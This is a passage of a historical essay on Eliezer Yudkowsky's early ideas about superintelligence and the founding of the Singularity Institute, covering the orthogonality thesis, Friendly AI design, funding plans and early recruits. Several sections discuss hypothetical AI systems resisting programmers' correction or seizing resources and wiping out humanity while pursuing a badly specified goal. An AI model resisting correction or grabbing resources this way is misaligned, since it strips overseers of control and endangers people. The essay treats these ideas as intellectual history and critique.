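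On this hypothesis, the builders' own values hardly matter, and builders should avoid meddling. Both men worried about builders who believed in Asimov's laws, the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that make robots protect and obey humans. Yudkowsky's slogan was that controlling minds with Asimov's laws is like going faster than light with Warp Drive. The hypothesis may also explain why he still wanted to go ahead six months later, when he called an AI's motives a coinflip. If facts about the universe already determined what a sane mind would do with humanity, no programmer could improve the odds.

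A sum is a poor model for a goal, however. Given 3 and 3, an adding machine prints 6 and a multiplying machine prints 9. The multiplying machine is correctly performing the operation it was built to perform, not making a mistake in addition. Minds that reason well should come to agree on facts such as the boiling point of water, but they may still have different goals.

Leitl's worry was more practical. He thought that rushing AI was at least as bad as rushing nanotechnology, and that it was foolish to count on the first superhuman mind to hold back while everybody else got "on the bus". Yudkowsky asked him what he proposed instead. If, as Brown assumed, every superintelligence is bound to cause a disaster, that is one reason to wait, because the disaster does not happen until somebody builds one.

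### Knowing what is right and doing it

The FAQ's argument and the September hypothesis both assume that a mind that knows what is right will do it. But an anthropologist may learn exactly what a religion demands of its believers and feel no urge to obey. A superintelligence could likewise understand human ethics, or the one true ethics if there is such a thing, without being motivated to follow it.

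In 2012, Bostrom named this point the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. This resembles David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but Bostrom used a narrower idea of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He warned against judging the range of possible minds by the range of human personalities, which is much narrower. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, he wrote, but their brains are nearly identical.

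*General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis, narrows it further to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, since it is always possible to make an agent stupider. The essay excludes goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, a highly intelligent machine that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In its theoretical form, the claim is that for any given goal, some possible algorithm would pursue it with extremely high intelligence.

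The thesis undermines step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument, which relied on intelligence alone to make the machine do what is right. But the thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not give the probability that the first superintelligence will have bad goals, and programmers could still give it good ones.

One can defend his old view with a strong form of moral realism, the position that moral truths exist whatever anyone thinks of them. The defender also claims that no rational mind can fully grasp such a truth without being moved to act on it. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. On this view, a superintelligence would be better than us at ethics for the same reason it would be better at mathematics. The anthropologist is not a counterexample because she studies people's beliefs about what is right, and those beliefs may be wrong.

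A defender of this argument would have to show that moral truths exist, that a machine could discover them, and that the motive they supply would outweigh the machine's other goals. Plenty of people sincerely believe they ought to give more to the poor and feel some pull to do it, but keep the money. The defender would also have to show that these truths require something good for humans, which Yudkowsky himself did not take for granted.

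The hardest task is to show that moral knowledge motivates every mind capable enough to be dangerous. Calling a mind rational only if moral truths move it guarantees the link for rational minds by definition, but it doesn't make other minds less dangerous. A machine that ignored morality could still plan and invent better than any human, even though it wouldn't count as rational.

Yudkowsky's 1999 hypothesis already allowed for insane Powers. He could disregard them only if they couldn't pursue any goal long enough to do serious harm, and he gave no evidence of that in the exchange. Another suggestion is that a mind needs philosophical ability to keep improving itself, and that this ability would also lead it to the right goal. But a mind also needs mathematical ability to improve itself, and few people would expect that ability to make it moral.

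### Friendly AI as a design task

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. He concluded that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over it, which relieved him because he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid. He began to change his mind when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless.

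He could easily answer from his premises that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But he saw that these people would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that promised to respect their wishes. The resulting conflict could do harm in the case he cared about, where life does have meaning.

Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die even in a meaningless universe. He did not want someone who was helping him out of altruism to regret it. He also could not keep quiet, because his rule was to always be ready to have his thoughts broadcast to the whole world. So he began to work out a backup morality, in case superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to think about morality in terms that a programmer could write into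 a machine, and he later believed that this mattered far more than his reasons for doing it.

The result was "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), a book-length document in which Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something programmers have to build. In his design, the AI has one top-level goal, Friendliness, and values everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to that goal. It has no reason to replace the goal, because it judges every proposed change to itself by its current goal, and a version of itself that cared less about people would do less for them.

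With such a design, the programmers might describe Friendliness badly and the AI might then resist correction. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about exactly what its goal was. It would treat the programmers' statements as evidence of what Friendliness is, much as a scientist treats a thermometer reading as evidence of the temperature. Their corrections would give it better information about the goal it already had, so it would have no reason to resist them.

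He did not want to give the AI a finished moral code. The revised Principles explain that Friendly AI emphasized equalling or exceeding human philosophical abilities, "not just specifying some particular brand of altruism". This keeps the sensible part of the principle of Intelligence, that the machine may discover its makers were wrong about ethics. But the programmers now have to supply both the wish to find the right morality and the standard for recognizing it. The FAQ's argument had overlooked the standard, even though a program cannot search for the right morality, or anything else, unless somebody has specified what counts as finding it.

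At first, Yudkowsky regarded all this as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also from 2008, he summarized his 2001 position that builders should choose a design they knew would be friendly over one they were unsure about. He was not yet sure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of these events and even of the years, but what he wrote at the time supports his account of a slow retreat. On 25 January 2002, he was still sending a subscriber who had asked about the purpose of life to the FAQ. But in the same discussion he also gave a very different answer. He wrote that evolution had accidentally built creatures who look for a meaning of life instead of being content with their inbuilt goals. Until people understood how that had happened, they could not even be sure that the question had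 no real answer. "Sigh," he added, and said that he really had to update the FAQ.

Yudkowsky says his old view finally collapsed when he grasped the general idea of an optimization process. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. A reader named Emil Gilliam asked him whether his ideas about AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design was probably too difficult for human engineers.

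Then he started a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a certain event to happen, and therefore forces the earlier events that lead to it. He realized that this effect, like intelligence and natural selection, "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", even though it did not think and had not evolved. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates this last step to 2003.

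It changed his view because a process of this kind has no inner sense of right and wrong that greater intelligence could bring out. A machine predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes, and picks the action with the best score. If somebody changes the scoring rule, the machine pursues different outcomes with the same skill.

He then realized that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly speaking, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

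Yudkowsky did not explain why, but his earlier reasoning suggests an answer. In 1998, he expected that a superintelligence would become inactive once it was certain that all goals have zero value. A careful reasoner may never be certain of that. As long as the machine thinks some goal might have real value, the possibility that nothing matters does not affect its choices, just as it did not affect his, and it keeps collecting whatever might help. Computers and energy help with almost any goal, so it would keep making more of them, even if it had to use people as raw material. It would stop only when it recognized the right goal, and nobody had told it how to do that. People could therefore die without serving any worthwhile goal, whereas in the Shiva-Singularity they would at least die for something better than themselves.

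Yudkowsky asked how he could have missed something so obvious for six years. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he blamed a double standard, since he was skilled at refuting other people's positions but had never examined his own as strictly. He also blamed haste, because with so many lives at stake he had thought he must go ahead with the best concepts he had, however vague. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he traced his error to an unspoken feeling that everything would be all right in the end. Although he had written about the Shiva-Singularity, he had mostly imagined superintelligences destroying humanity because they knew better than we do, and had paid much less attention to the chance that a programmer's mistake would lead them to do it.

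## How the creed shaped the institute's founding purpose

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published both the Principles and a plan for acting on them, *The Plan to Singularity*. It described the software that people would have to write, the organization that would pay for it and the opposition they might meet. He wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real. According to Timelines, subscribers to the Singularitarian mailing list had known about the plan since September 1999, when he called it "Creating the Singularity". The Extropians received it on New Year's Day in a post headed *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The post gave 2010 as the target date, assuming that work started soon.

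### An industry to hurry AI along

The strategy followed from Yudkowsky's guesses about when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Getting AI before nanotechnology meant fitting twenty years of progress into ten, or doubling the field's pace. Finishing by 2005, the date he preferred, meant quadrupling it. He thought money could speed up AI fairly easily, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up.

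Yudkowsky believed that a true mind was "simply too complex" for any single project with a realistic budget. He planned for a small team to write the core, consisting of a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore, and give away the source code. Volunteers would test and improve it, as they did with Linux. Companies would join in because the first uses, helping programmers find bugs and making software cheaper to write, would be mundane and profitable. His model was the Web, for which a few people had designed the protocols and the rest of the world had supplied the pages. Once an industry had grown up around Aicore, a final project would build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

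Yudkowsky's best evidence that such software could be useful was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had come up with new ideas in game-playing and chip design. He thought even matching Eurisko would be enough for the early stages. But its source code was unavailable, so nobody could easily find out the limits of the approach.

The plan would also have let anyone download the tools for building a seed AI, including people who gave no thought to what the AI would do. In September 1999, Yudkowsky had supposed that a builder's intentions would hardly affect a superintelligence's goals. If that were true, releasing the tools would be less reckless than it sounds, but it is much harder to defend if the builder has to make the AI benevolent.

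### Staff and money

The plan called for a nonprofit, the "Singularity Institute", to pay for the first prototype, support the volunteers with a website and legal help, and fund the final project. Yudkowsky expected it to start with one or two full-time developers. With a major sponsor or some grants, it would grow to a couple of dozen people, among them publicists and a few researchers. He tied its growth to funding instead of dates:

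| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work, a board and charity status |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | Flare and Aicore, with at least two full-time developers |
| Mid-term | About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, conventions and an office |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, further research and mass publicity |

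He warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses. As a check, he noted that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, had spent $404,000 in 1997. He estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 available to last at least three years. The money would support one developer working on Flare and himself working on Aicore.

He argued that the institute had to be a public charity because private foundations seldom gave grants to anyone else and donations would be tax-deductible. He rejected venture capital because investors would want to keep the code secret, which would mean ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. Investors would also want a profit, whereas the institute was "trying to bring about the end of the human condition". He hoped to find at least one donor wealthy enough that the institute could stop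 worrying about money, and eventually to make the Singularity the favorite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires.

Yudkowsky also wanted to pay people properly. He thought that trying to create a Singularity was as valid a job as running a factory, and that nobody should have to make sacrifices to prove their altruism. He believed much charitable work existed to ease the consciences of people who made their living elsewhere, and wrote that the Singularity was "not conscience-salve". Under Apotheosis, however, he had praised the work for relieving him of guilt.

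### Who would decide what the AI does

The part of the plan closest to the creed concerns power inside the institute. Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which the engineers have a working seed AI and tell the board of directors that they are almost ready to run it. The directors are donors who liked the sound of the Singularity but never adjusted to the idea. When it arrives, they lose their nerve or demand that the engineers build in something like Asimov's laws.

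He therefore wanted to keep the decision away from the board. On who should decide how to program the final AI, he wrote "Well, me, of course", and then, more generally, "whoever knows the most about the seed AI". He ruled out a vote among Singularitarians and even a vote of the whole planet. He considered these engineering questions, and thought that treating them as political would give governments and television commentators a reason to interfere.

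A decision about what happens to everyone on Earth is political, whoever makes it. Yudkowsky offered the reassurance that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" on purpose, but an expert can still do it by accident. He later said that the goal system he designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, and presumably nobody understood that design better than he did.

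To protect the engineers from the directors, Yudkowsky proposed an "open organization". The institute would publish its accounts and, if he got his way, everyone's salary. Contracts would let the staff resign together and take the contact lists with them. Because the code was open, they could tell an interfering board, "We'll pack up our code and leave." He conceded that they would still need to persuade a major funder to follow them. These arrangements did not protect people outside the institute from the engineers.

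### The founding and the abandoned strategy

Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to be the institute's founder. He thought he had the wrong personality for it and saw his job as writing the AI, so he invited anyone with charisma and a talent for organizing to get in touch. The institute had been founded by the end of July 2000.

Sources disagree about the day the institute was founded. According to its "About" page, quoted in Timelines, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky incorporated it on 27 July under Georgia's nonprofit law. A copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, which a blogger posted as *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives 22 July, places the founding in Atlanta and omits Sabine Atkins. The later date is better because it comes from the institute and refers to a definite legal act. The founders might have agreed on the 22nd to go ahead and incorporated five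 days later, but the article doesn't explain its date.

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropian mailing list. By September, Atkins was signing his messages as the institute's Director, and Yudkowsky was signing his as Research Fellow. Yudkowsky now had a wealthy backer and roughly the division of labor he had asked for.

Timelines records that Yudkowsky had already marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000. A note at the top of *The Plan to Singularity*, in the copy last modified in April 2001, explains that the AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky attributed these changes to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", and thought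 the job might take fewer resources than he had believed. If it proved harder, the old strategy would remain a fallback.

This was a large change of mind to base on a design document. In January he had thought a mind was too complex for one project, and the note cites no working program that showed otherwise. Giving up open source also removed his open organization's main safeguard, because engineers who quarreled with the board could no longer count on leaving with the code.

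On 23 July 2001, the institute revived one piece of the January strategy by launching Flare as an open-source project under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the 2005 article, the institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year later, having decided that inventing a new language for AI only reflected ignorance of the underlying theory. The institute also stayed small. Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, was only its second full-time employee, according to the same article.

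### "We're here to build the superintelligence"

A few weeks after the institute's founding, Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent Extropian, asked whether it meant to research the coming Singularity and find ways of dealing with the growth of machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

He then explained why he would not discuss it further. He wrote that people should debate to decide what to do, "not to impress the world with how uncertain you're pretending to be". He said that he and his colleagues had refined their analysis until they knew this course was significantly more promising than any other, and that "time is valuable".

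Atkins, the institute's director, was more accommodating when he quoted the exchange in a message of 3 September 2000. He pointed out that John Smart, who ran a website called Singularity Watch, was working on the "other stuff", such as studying the Singularity, spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences. So Atkins also thought that Vita-More's first option described somebody else's work.

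Vita-More's alternatives overlapped more than Yudkowsky implied in his answer. Building a superintelligence would require a great deal of research, and his reason for building one rested on beliefs about what it would do. He was right that analysis should eventually lead to action. But he said only that he and his colleagues had finished the analysis, which could not help an outsider judge whether they had done it well. At the time, he still believed the moral proof, and he later found a flaw in it.

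The reply reflects the creed, because in the Principles he had narrowed "Singularitarian" to mean someone who acts. It also shows that he applied little of the creed's humility to the central project, even though he had warned under Nonsuppression that human-level minds could not trust their own judgment about the future.

### Statements of purpose compared

The 2005 article linked to the institute's articles of incorporation and bylaws but did not quote their statement of purpose. The best evidence for the formal purpose is the institute's annual charity tax returns. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists returns back to 2000, and Timelines quotes the purpose given in the first, a purpose the institute kept until 2006.

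The institute also described its work and purpose when it became a tax-exempt charity. Yudkowsky announced the news to the Extropians on 8 April in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), remarking that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, on the Foresight Institute's news page, he reported that the institute was analyzing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". The institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI.

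Its website was running by September 2000. The early introduction to the Singularity stayed up until October 2002, when new pages replaced it, including one called "Why Work Toward the Singularity", as Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced. A blog post, *The Singularity Institute* (2004), preserves some of the institute's later description of itself. These are the main statements:

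| When | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | The Extropians | "We're here to build the superintelligence" |
| Tax years 2000 to 2006 | The tax authorities, as quoted by Timelines | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| April 2001 | Foresight's readers, in the announcement by Yudkowsky | "to directly implement the Singularity" |
| April 2004 | The public, as quoted in *The Singularity Institute* | "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" |

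All four commit the institute to making something rather than preventing a disaster. By contrast, MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) states its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact".

The word "Friendly" appears only in the tax return and may slightly postdate the founding. A charity normally completes its return after the year has ended, so the entry for 2000 probably dates from 2001. By April 2001, Yudkowsky was circulating a preliminary text called "Friendly AI" for comment. His concern about benevolence could be older than the word, because he had begun designing his backup morality in 2000.

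The audience may explain some of the differences. In the Plan, Yudkowsky advised Singularitarians to leave the more shocking ideas out of introductory texts, as long as a reader who later learned the whole story would not feel deceived. "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" meets that condition because it accurately describes a seed AI, and it would alarm an official much less than talk of ending the human condition. However, nothing shows that he had this advice in mind when the institute completed the form.

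Wikipedia's editors have described the founding purpose in several ways. According to the 2005 article, Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the institute after long discussions of the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. In the version copied as *Singularity Institute* (2011), the purpose was to develop safe AI software. In another version, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it was "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence".

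The last of these is right that Yudkowsky was in a hurry, since he wanted AI ten years earlier than he thought it would otherwise come. But it suggests that the organization set out to speed up the whole field, which was the strategy in January 2000 but one he had dropped by September. The 2011 wording fits the tax return well enough, though "safe" makes the aim sound more cautious than anything Yudkowsky told Vita-More. The founders' writings from the time indicate that their purpose was to build a superintelligence themselves, and soon. By the spring of 2001 at the latest, they had added that it must be benevolent.

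### From principles to decisions

Yudkowsky published the Principles and the Plan on the same day, after working on the Plan for months, so an idea found in both need not have started as a principle. The best evidence of a link is a passage in which he defends a practical choice with the same reasoning he used in the Principles. Several principles pass this test:

- **Activism:** the Plan defines the Singularity as a goal that Singularitarians pursue, and he wanted an institute because full-time workers would get there faster.
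- **Solidarity:** its call for speed sets the target dates. It also supplies an argument against starting a company, since by the time the company had gone public, "the planet will probably have fried".
- **Apotheosis:** the Plan allows for Singularitarians getting rich along the way but puts the Singularity first, because "no IPO profit can compare to immortality and transhumanity".
- **Intelligence:** the seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and a mature board would accept the risk of not meddling with it.
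- **Independence:** he did not see how it would help the Singularity to give the board "any privileged status in the Singularitarian community".

The case for Independence is the strongest, because the open organization is an attempt to put a moral claim about authority into practice through contracts and published accounts. The institute only partly adopted this proposal, giving up open-source AI within months. It also kept some distance from the wider movement. It hosted the Singularitarian mailing list, but the list's page told subscribers to regard it as under the control of "the individual Eliezer Yudkowsky". This kept the institute from ruling the community but left Yudkowsky in charge of the list where its members met.

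The other links between the creed and the institute's purpose are inferences. Charity status suits Globalism, since a charity has no owners who could claim the Singularity as their property, but Yudkowsky defended it on practical grounds, citing grants, taxes and the drawbacks of investors. When discussing the institute's finances, he came closest to Globalism in remarking that it should accept small donations because "It's Their Planet Too".

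The creed's principle of Ultratechnology restricts Singularitarians to technological means but allows brain implants as readily as AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky chose AI because of his estimates of what could arrive before nanotechnology.

The principle called "Singularity" holds that people who expect very different things from the event should still act in much the same way. This may have influenced Yudkowsky's advice on publicity. He recommended staying vague at first about how superhuman minds would help, so that readers could imagine whatever they were ready for. He argued that this would avoid frightening people without lying to them.

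Nonsuppression fits the decision to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. By 2001, Yudkowsky had reason to worry about what those projects might build, and he chose to persuade their designers instead of calling for restrictions. He had argued similarly in the Plan, warning that supporters of uploading who sabotaged AI would only make nanotechnological war more likely. But Yudkowsky was the institute's only official researcher until June 2004, and persuasion was probably the only way it could influence other projects.

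## What drew the early supporters

The institute also relied on persuasion to find money and staff, and Yudkowsky had written the creed partly with recruits in mind. He wrote that one aim of the Principles was "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme" (a meme is an idea that spreads from person to person). He had begun recruiting through a mailing list nine months before he published the Principles.

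### The Singularitarian mailing list

The list opened on 11 April 1999. In its charter, Yudkowsky named three recurring complaints among the Extropians: they rarely discussed what to do now, nobody in the discussion had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. He responded by choosing the members himself. Applicants could send him the first post they meant to write, or a link showing why he should be begging them to join. Otherwise they had to say how long they had known about the Singularity, what they could contribute and who could vouch for them.

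He offered membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", but his standards were "sensitive to supply and demand". Singularitarians seemed to have plenty of brains and little money, so he was willing to relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Enthusiasts with nothing scarce to offer had to meet "the strictest standards" of intelligence, manners and practicality. He hoped the millionaires would learn some dedication from the enthusiasts and teach them some practical sense.

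According to *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prominent Extropians included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and three men suspected of inventing Bitcoin.

The charter banned discussion of "Whether a future is desirable in principle", personal improvement techniques, philosophy, ethics and any question that did not bear on an immediate choice. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, or recommend one as a good thing to popularize, but had to take anything longer to the Extropian list. When someone posted an article, another member could respond and the author could answer, but then they had to stop. Yudkowsky allowed a still unsatisfied critic to write a counter-article if it was equally good and appeared at least a week after the first.

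The list banned debate about whether the Singularity was a good idea. This was reasonable for a working group that didn't want to keep reopening the question of its purpose, and the Extropians were already debating it at length. The ban suited people who had made up their minds, but the easier terms for millionaires also let in people with doubts. They could not raise those doubts on the list, and the enthusiasts could not try to convince them there.

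Yudkowsky said that choosing the list's members gave him no authority over other Singularitarians, only "the job of guessing" who was one. He asked members to treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public, and not to discuss the ideas with their friends. This protected people's business plans and personal finances, but it makes it hard to tell whether the list attracted any tycoons. The institute's first wealthy backer, Brian Atkins, met Yudkowsky on the Extropian list, which allowed debate on any subject.

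### Whom the Plan tried to reach

In section 1.3 of *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that publicity should win supporters and avoid creating opponents. He wanted internet tycoons and programmers, especially open-source programmers, to hear the whole doctrine. Other lovers of technology, from science-fiction fans to readers of Wired, would get "Singularity-ownership memes", presumably the idea that the Singularity belonged to them too. His main concern about politicians, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs was how they would react.

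He thought the easiest and safest path required rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and programmers who believed in seed AI. It also required supercomputer vendors who would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. He doubted that this was possible, because it depended on hardly anyone else hearing about the Singularity and believing in it. He saw an ethical question in leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it "somewhat moot" because the idea would get out eventually.

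That is a poor answer to the ethical question, because people need to hear about the Singularity in time to influence it. Yudkowsky had written under Solidarity that the Singularity belonged to all of humanity, yet in the Plan he would have been happy with a "rapid, quiet" one that most people learned about afterwards.

He did not count on the middle class for funding, because even institutions that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. He thought every true hacker wanted to "code an AI and save the world", but he did not intend to rely on that desire, which is partly why he wanted the software to be profitable.

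### Brian and Sabine Atkins

Yudkowsky found his large donor within seven months. Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute with him in July 2000, and he later recalled that Brian was paying for it. According to Timelines, the institute began accepting donations only in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status, so the Atkinses presumably covered most of its costs for the first eight months.

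It is unclear how much the early supporters gave. Timelines lists the dates of big donations among the questions its readers will find difficult or impossible to answer. The institute's early tax returns are the obvious place to look for the amounts.

Little is known about their reasons either. Sabine Atkins's are unknown, and the main account of Brian's comes from Yudkowsky, whom Brian was paying. Yudkowsky called him an altruist and guessed that he also wanted to avoid dying.

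Brian Atkins was also concerned about how AI research was done. On 24 October 2000, he told the Extropians that without discussions like theirs, AI researchers would do "clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly. He added that they did so anyway, but that some were waking up to "the all important friendly AI issue".

In another message, which Yudkowsky quoted that night, Atkins listed people who were thinking about the issue or might soon start. They included Yudkowsky; Ben Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky was "working on"; and Minsky, who had attended Yudkowsky's talk on friendly AI at a recent Foresight Institute gathering. Minsky had suggested that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, might wipe out humanity along the way. Yudkowsky was not impressed and considered this an early stage of thinking about the subject.

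Within three months of the founding, the institute's backer, Atkins, was worried about badly designed AI and was using the phrase "friendly AI". This makes it less likely that the word "Friendly" in the first tax return was an afterthought. But Atkins was explaining which research he feared, and did not say whether that fear had led him to fund the institute.

### Six lives for ten dollars

Atkins's remarks came from a quarrel about money for a different organization, the Extropy Institute. Its leader had just admitted to "extremely limited funds" in *ExI memberships* (More, 2000). In remarks published in the Roots of Progress newsletter, More later recalled that two graduate students had started the institute with no money, which he thought was "not the best way to start an organization". He said this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of the movement.

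Yudkowsky urged people to give, and in doing so he put a price on the creed's moral argument. He supposed that the Extropy Institute would spend a million dollars in all before the Singularity and contribute a hundredth of one percent to its success. With six billion people alive,

6,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 600,000 lives

or six lives for every ten dollars. He got the same answer by supposing that the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity forward by four days, since

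4 × 150,000 = 600,000 lives

He doubted that the Red Cross could save six more lives with another thousand dollars, so he judged a donation to the Extropians to be about a hundred times as effective.

A subscriber called Zero Powers thought Yudkowsky's estimate overstated the good the Extropy Institute was doing. Another subscriber, Brent Allsop, asked him what a more realistic value might be. Allsop argued that money spent now was worth more than money spent in ten or twenty years, because reaching the Singularity sooner would bring "immortal salvation" to more people. His question was fair, but nobody could have answered it because Yudkowsky had measured neither the hundredth of a percent nor the four days. A guess a hundred times smaller would have put the Extropians level with the Red Cross.

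Samantha Atkins (not Sabine) made a more serious objection. She hoped Yudkowsky was joking, because it was "not at all clear" to her that the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. She thought the work had to be much broader than racing toward it. By Yudkowsky's own figures, if a failed Singularity kills everyone and hurrying by four days lowers the chance of success by one hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss is 600,000 lives, which cancels the whole gain from hurrying.

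Brian Atkins replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity when he used the word. This clarifies the term but does not answer the objection, because donors can only fund an attempt at a friendly Singularity, and that attempt may produce an unfriendly one.

Some Extropians had already rejected other parts of the program. Eugene Leitl thought it reckless to rush AI, and den Otter did not trust the machine that would result. People who were merely curious could join John Smart's Singularity Watch lists, which required only an email address and a location, much less than Yudkowsky's. In 2000, Smart described a "Singularity Watcher" as someone who was "not necessarily convinced (or happy!)" that the Singularity would happen but did not want to be caught off guard. He offered news and a reading list, and told subscribers that understanding the Singularity would help them invest.

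### SL4

Yudkowsky had started another mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), in February 2000. He had been arguing on the Extropian list that most people cannot think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and SL4 was for discussing the most shocking ones. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. The Extropy Institute lent its server for the members' first live chat, so the two groups were still on good terms.

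Subscribers could at least discuss whether the future would be good. In March 2000, one of them forwarded a Washington Post article about Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A, the chief executive of Fact Technologies, responded by recommending the kind of technology his own company was developing, which he thought could spread human control through the universe without making people less human. Yudkowsky had wanted to attract businessmen, and some of them evidently had their own products to promote.

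### Why people joined

The fullest account by a recruit is *my recollection of how this all got started*, a LessWrong post by an early member of SL4 whose interest in technology came before any fear of catastrophe. The author found the Extropians in the late 1990s, probably through the technology news site Slashdot, and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". An important question on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the author eventually agreed.

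The author, writing more than twenty years later, is vague about dates. When SL4 began, Yudkowsky still believed he had proved that creating a superintelligence was right if anything was, so the arguments about danger probably came later. Agreeing with him also didn't make people useful. The author recalls that members were "too stupid to help", and that Yudkowsky once became so frustrated with the author's reasoning that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. But talking with the others online was "a lot of fun", which may have kept some people around as effectively as any argument did.

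Michael Anissimov seems to have cared about preventing both death and catastrophe. He began volunteering for the institute in about 2002, when he was around eighteen (World Transformed gives his age in 2005 as 21). He was a founding director of the Immortality Institute, a nonprofit that aimed to abolish "nonconsensual death". Yet in Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Anissimov*, he urged people who wanted longer lives to concentrate first on preventing existential catastrophe. He argued that economic and social pressures would produce life extension anyway, whereas everyone expects somebody else to deal with existential risk.

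The incentives he described are real, since a company can sell a treatment for aging but cannot easily charge people for preventing a disaster. His argument also shows how someone could go from fearing death to working on AI. It does not establish that he took that route himself, because he was explaining what others should do.

Even less evidence exists about what drew Tyler Emerson, the executive director. The institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, lists his focus as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning, but doesn't explain why he wanted to use those skills at the institute. It also thanks nine volunteers by name, including Christian Rovner, who had made "tangible progress each week for eight weeks", but doesn't give their reasons for helping.

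The bulletin is better evidence of which motives the institute hoped to find. It tells altruists that greater intelligence would make Alzheimer's disease and AIDS much easier to treat, and calls the institute a "rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". It offers people with technical ambitions a part in building the world's first artificial general intelligence. The institute was looking for "Singularitarians with software engineering and cognitive science expertise", so it was still recruiting under the creed's name in 2004. Yudkowsky was one of the development team's two confirmed members. Anders Sandberg, of the Swedish think tank Eudoxa, contributed a statement praising the research as a bold attempt on the mathematician Steve Smale's problem of finding the limits of intelligence, but he did not say that he was joining the work.

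The same issue lists the donors for March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Two other people gave $200 each, and five more had pledged a total of $280 a month. If those five paid in both months, the institute received

7,000 + 1,200 + 400 + (2 × 280) = $9,160

Evans and Rauhala supplied about 90% of that, so the institute depended on large donors even more than the Plan had predicted. But at that rate, total donations would have come to about $55,000 a year, roughly half the minimum Yudkowsky had set for the first stage of real work. The institute was also trying to raise $10,000 in matching pledges for his "subsistence salary", although he had argued in 2000 that nobody should have to make sacrifices for the Singularity. Neither of the Atkinses appears among the donors named for those months.

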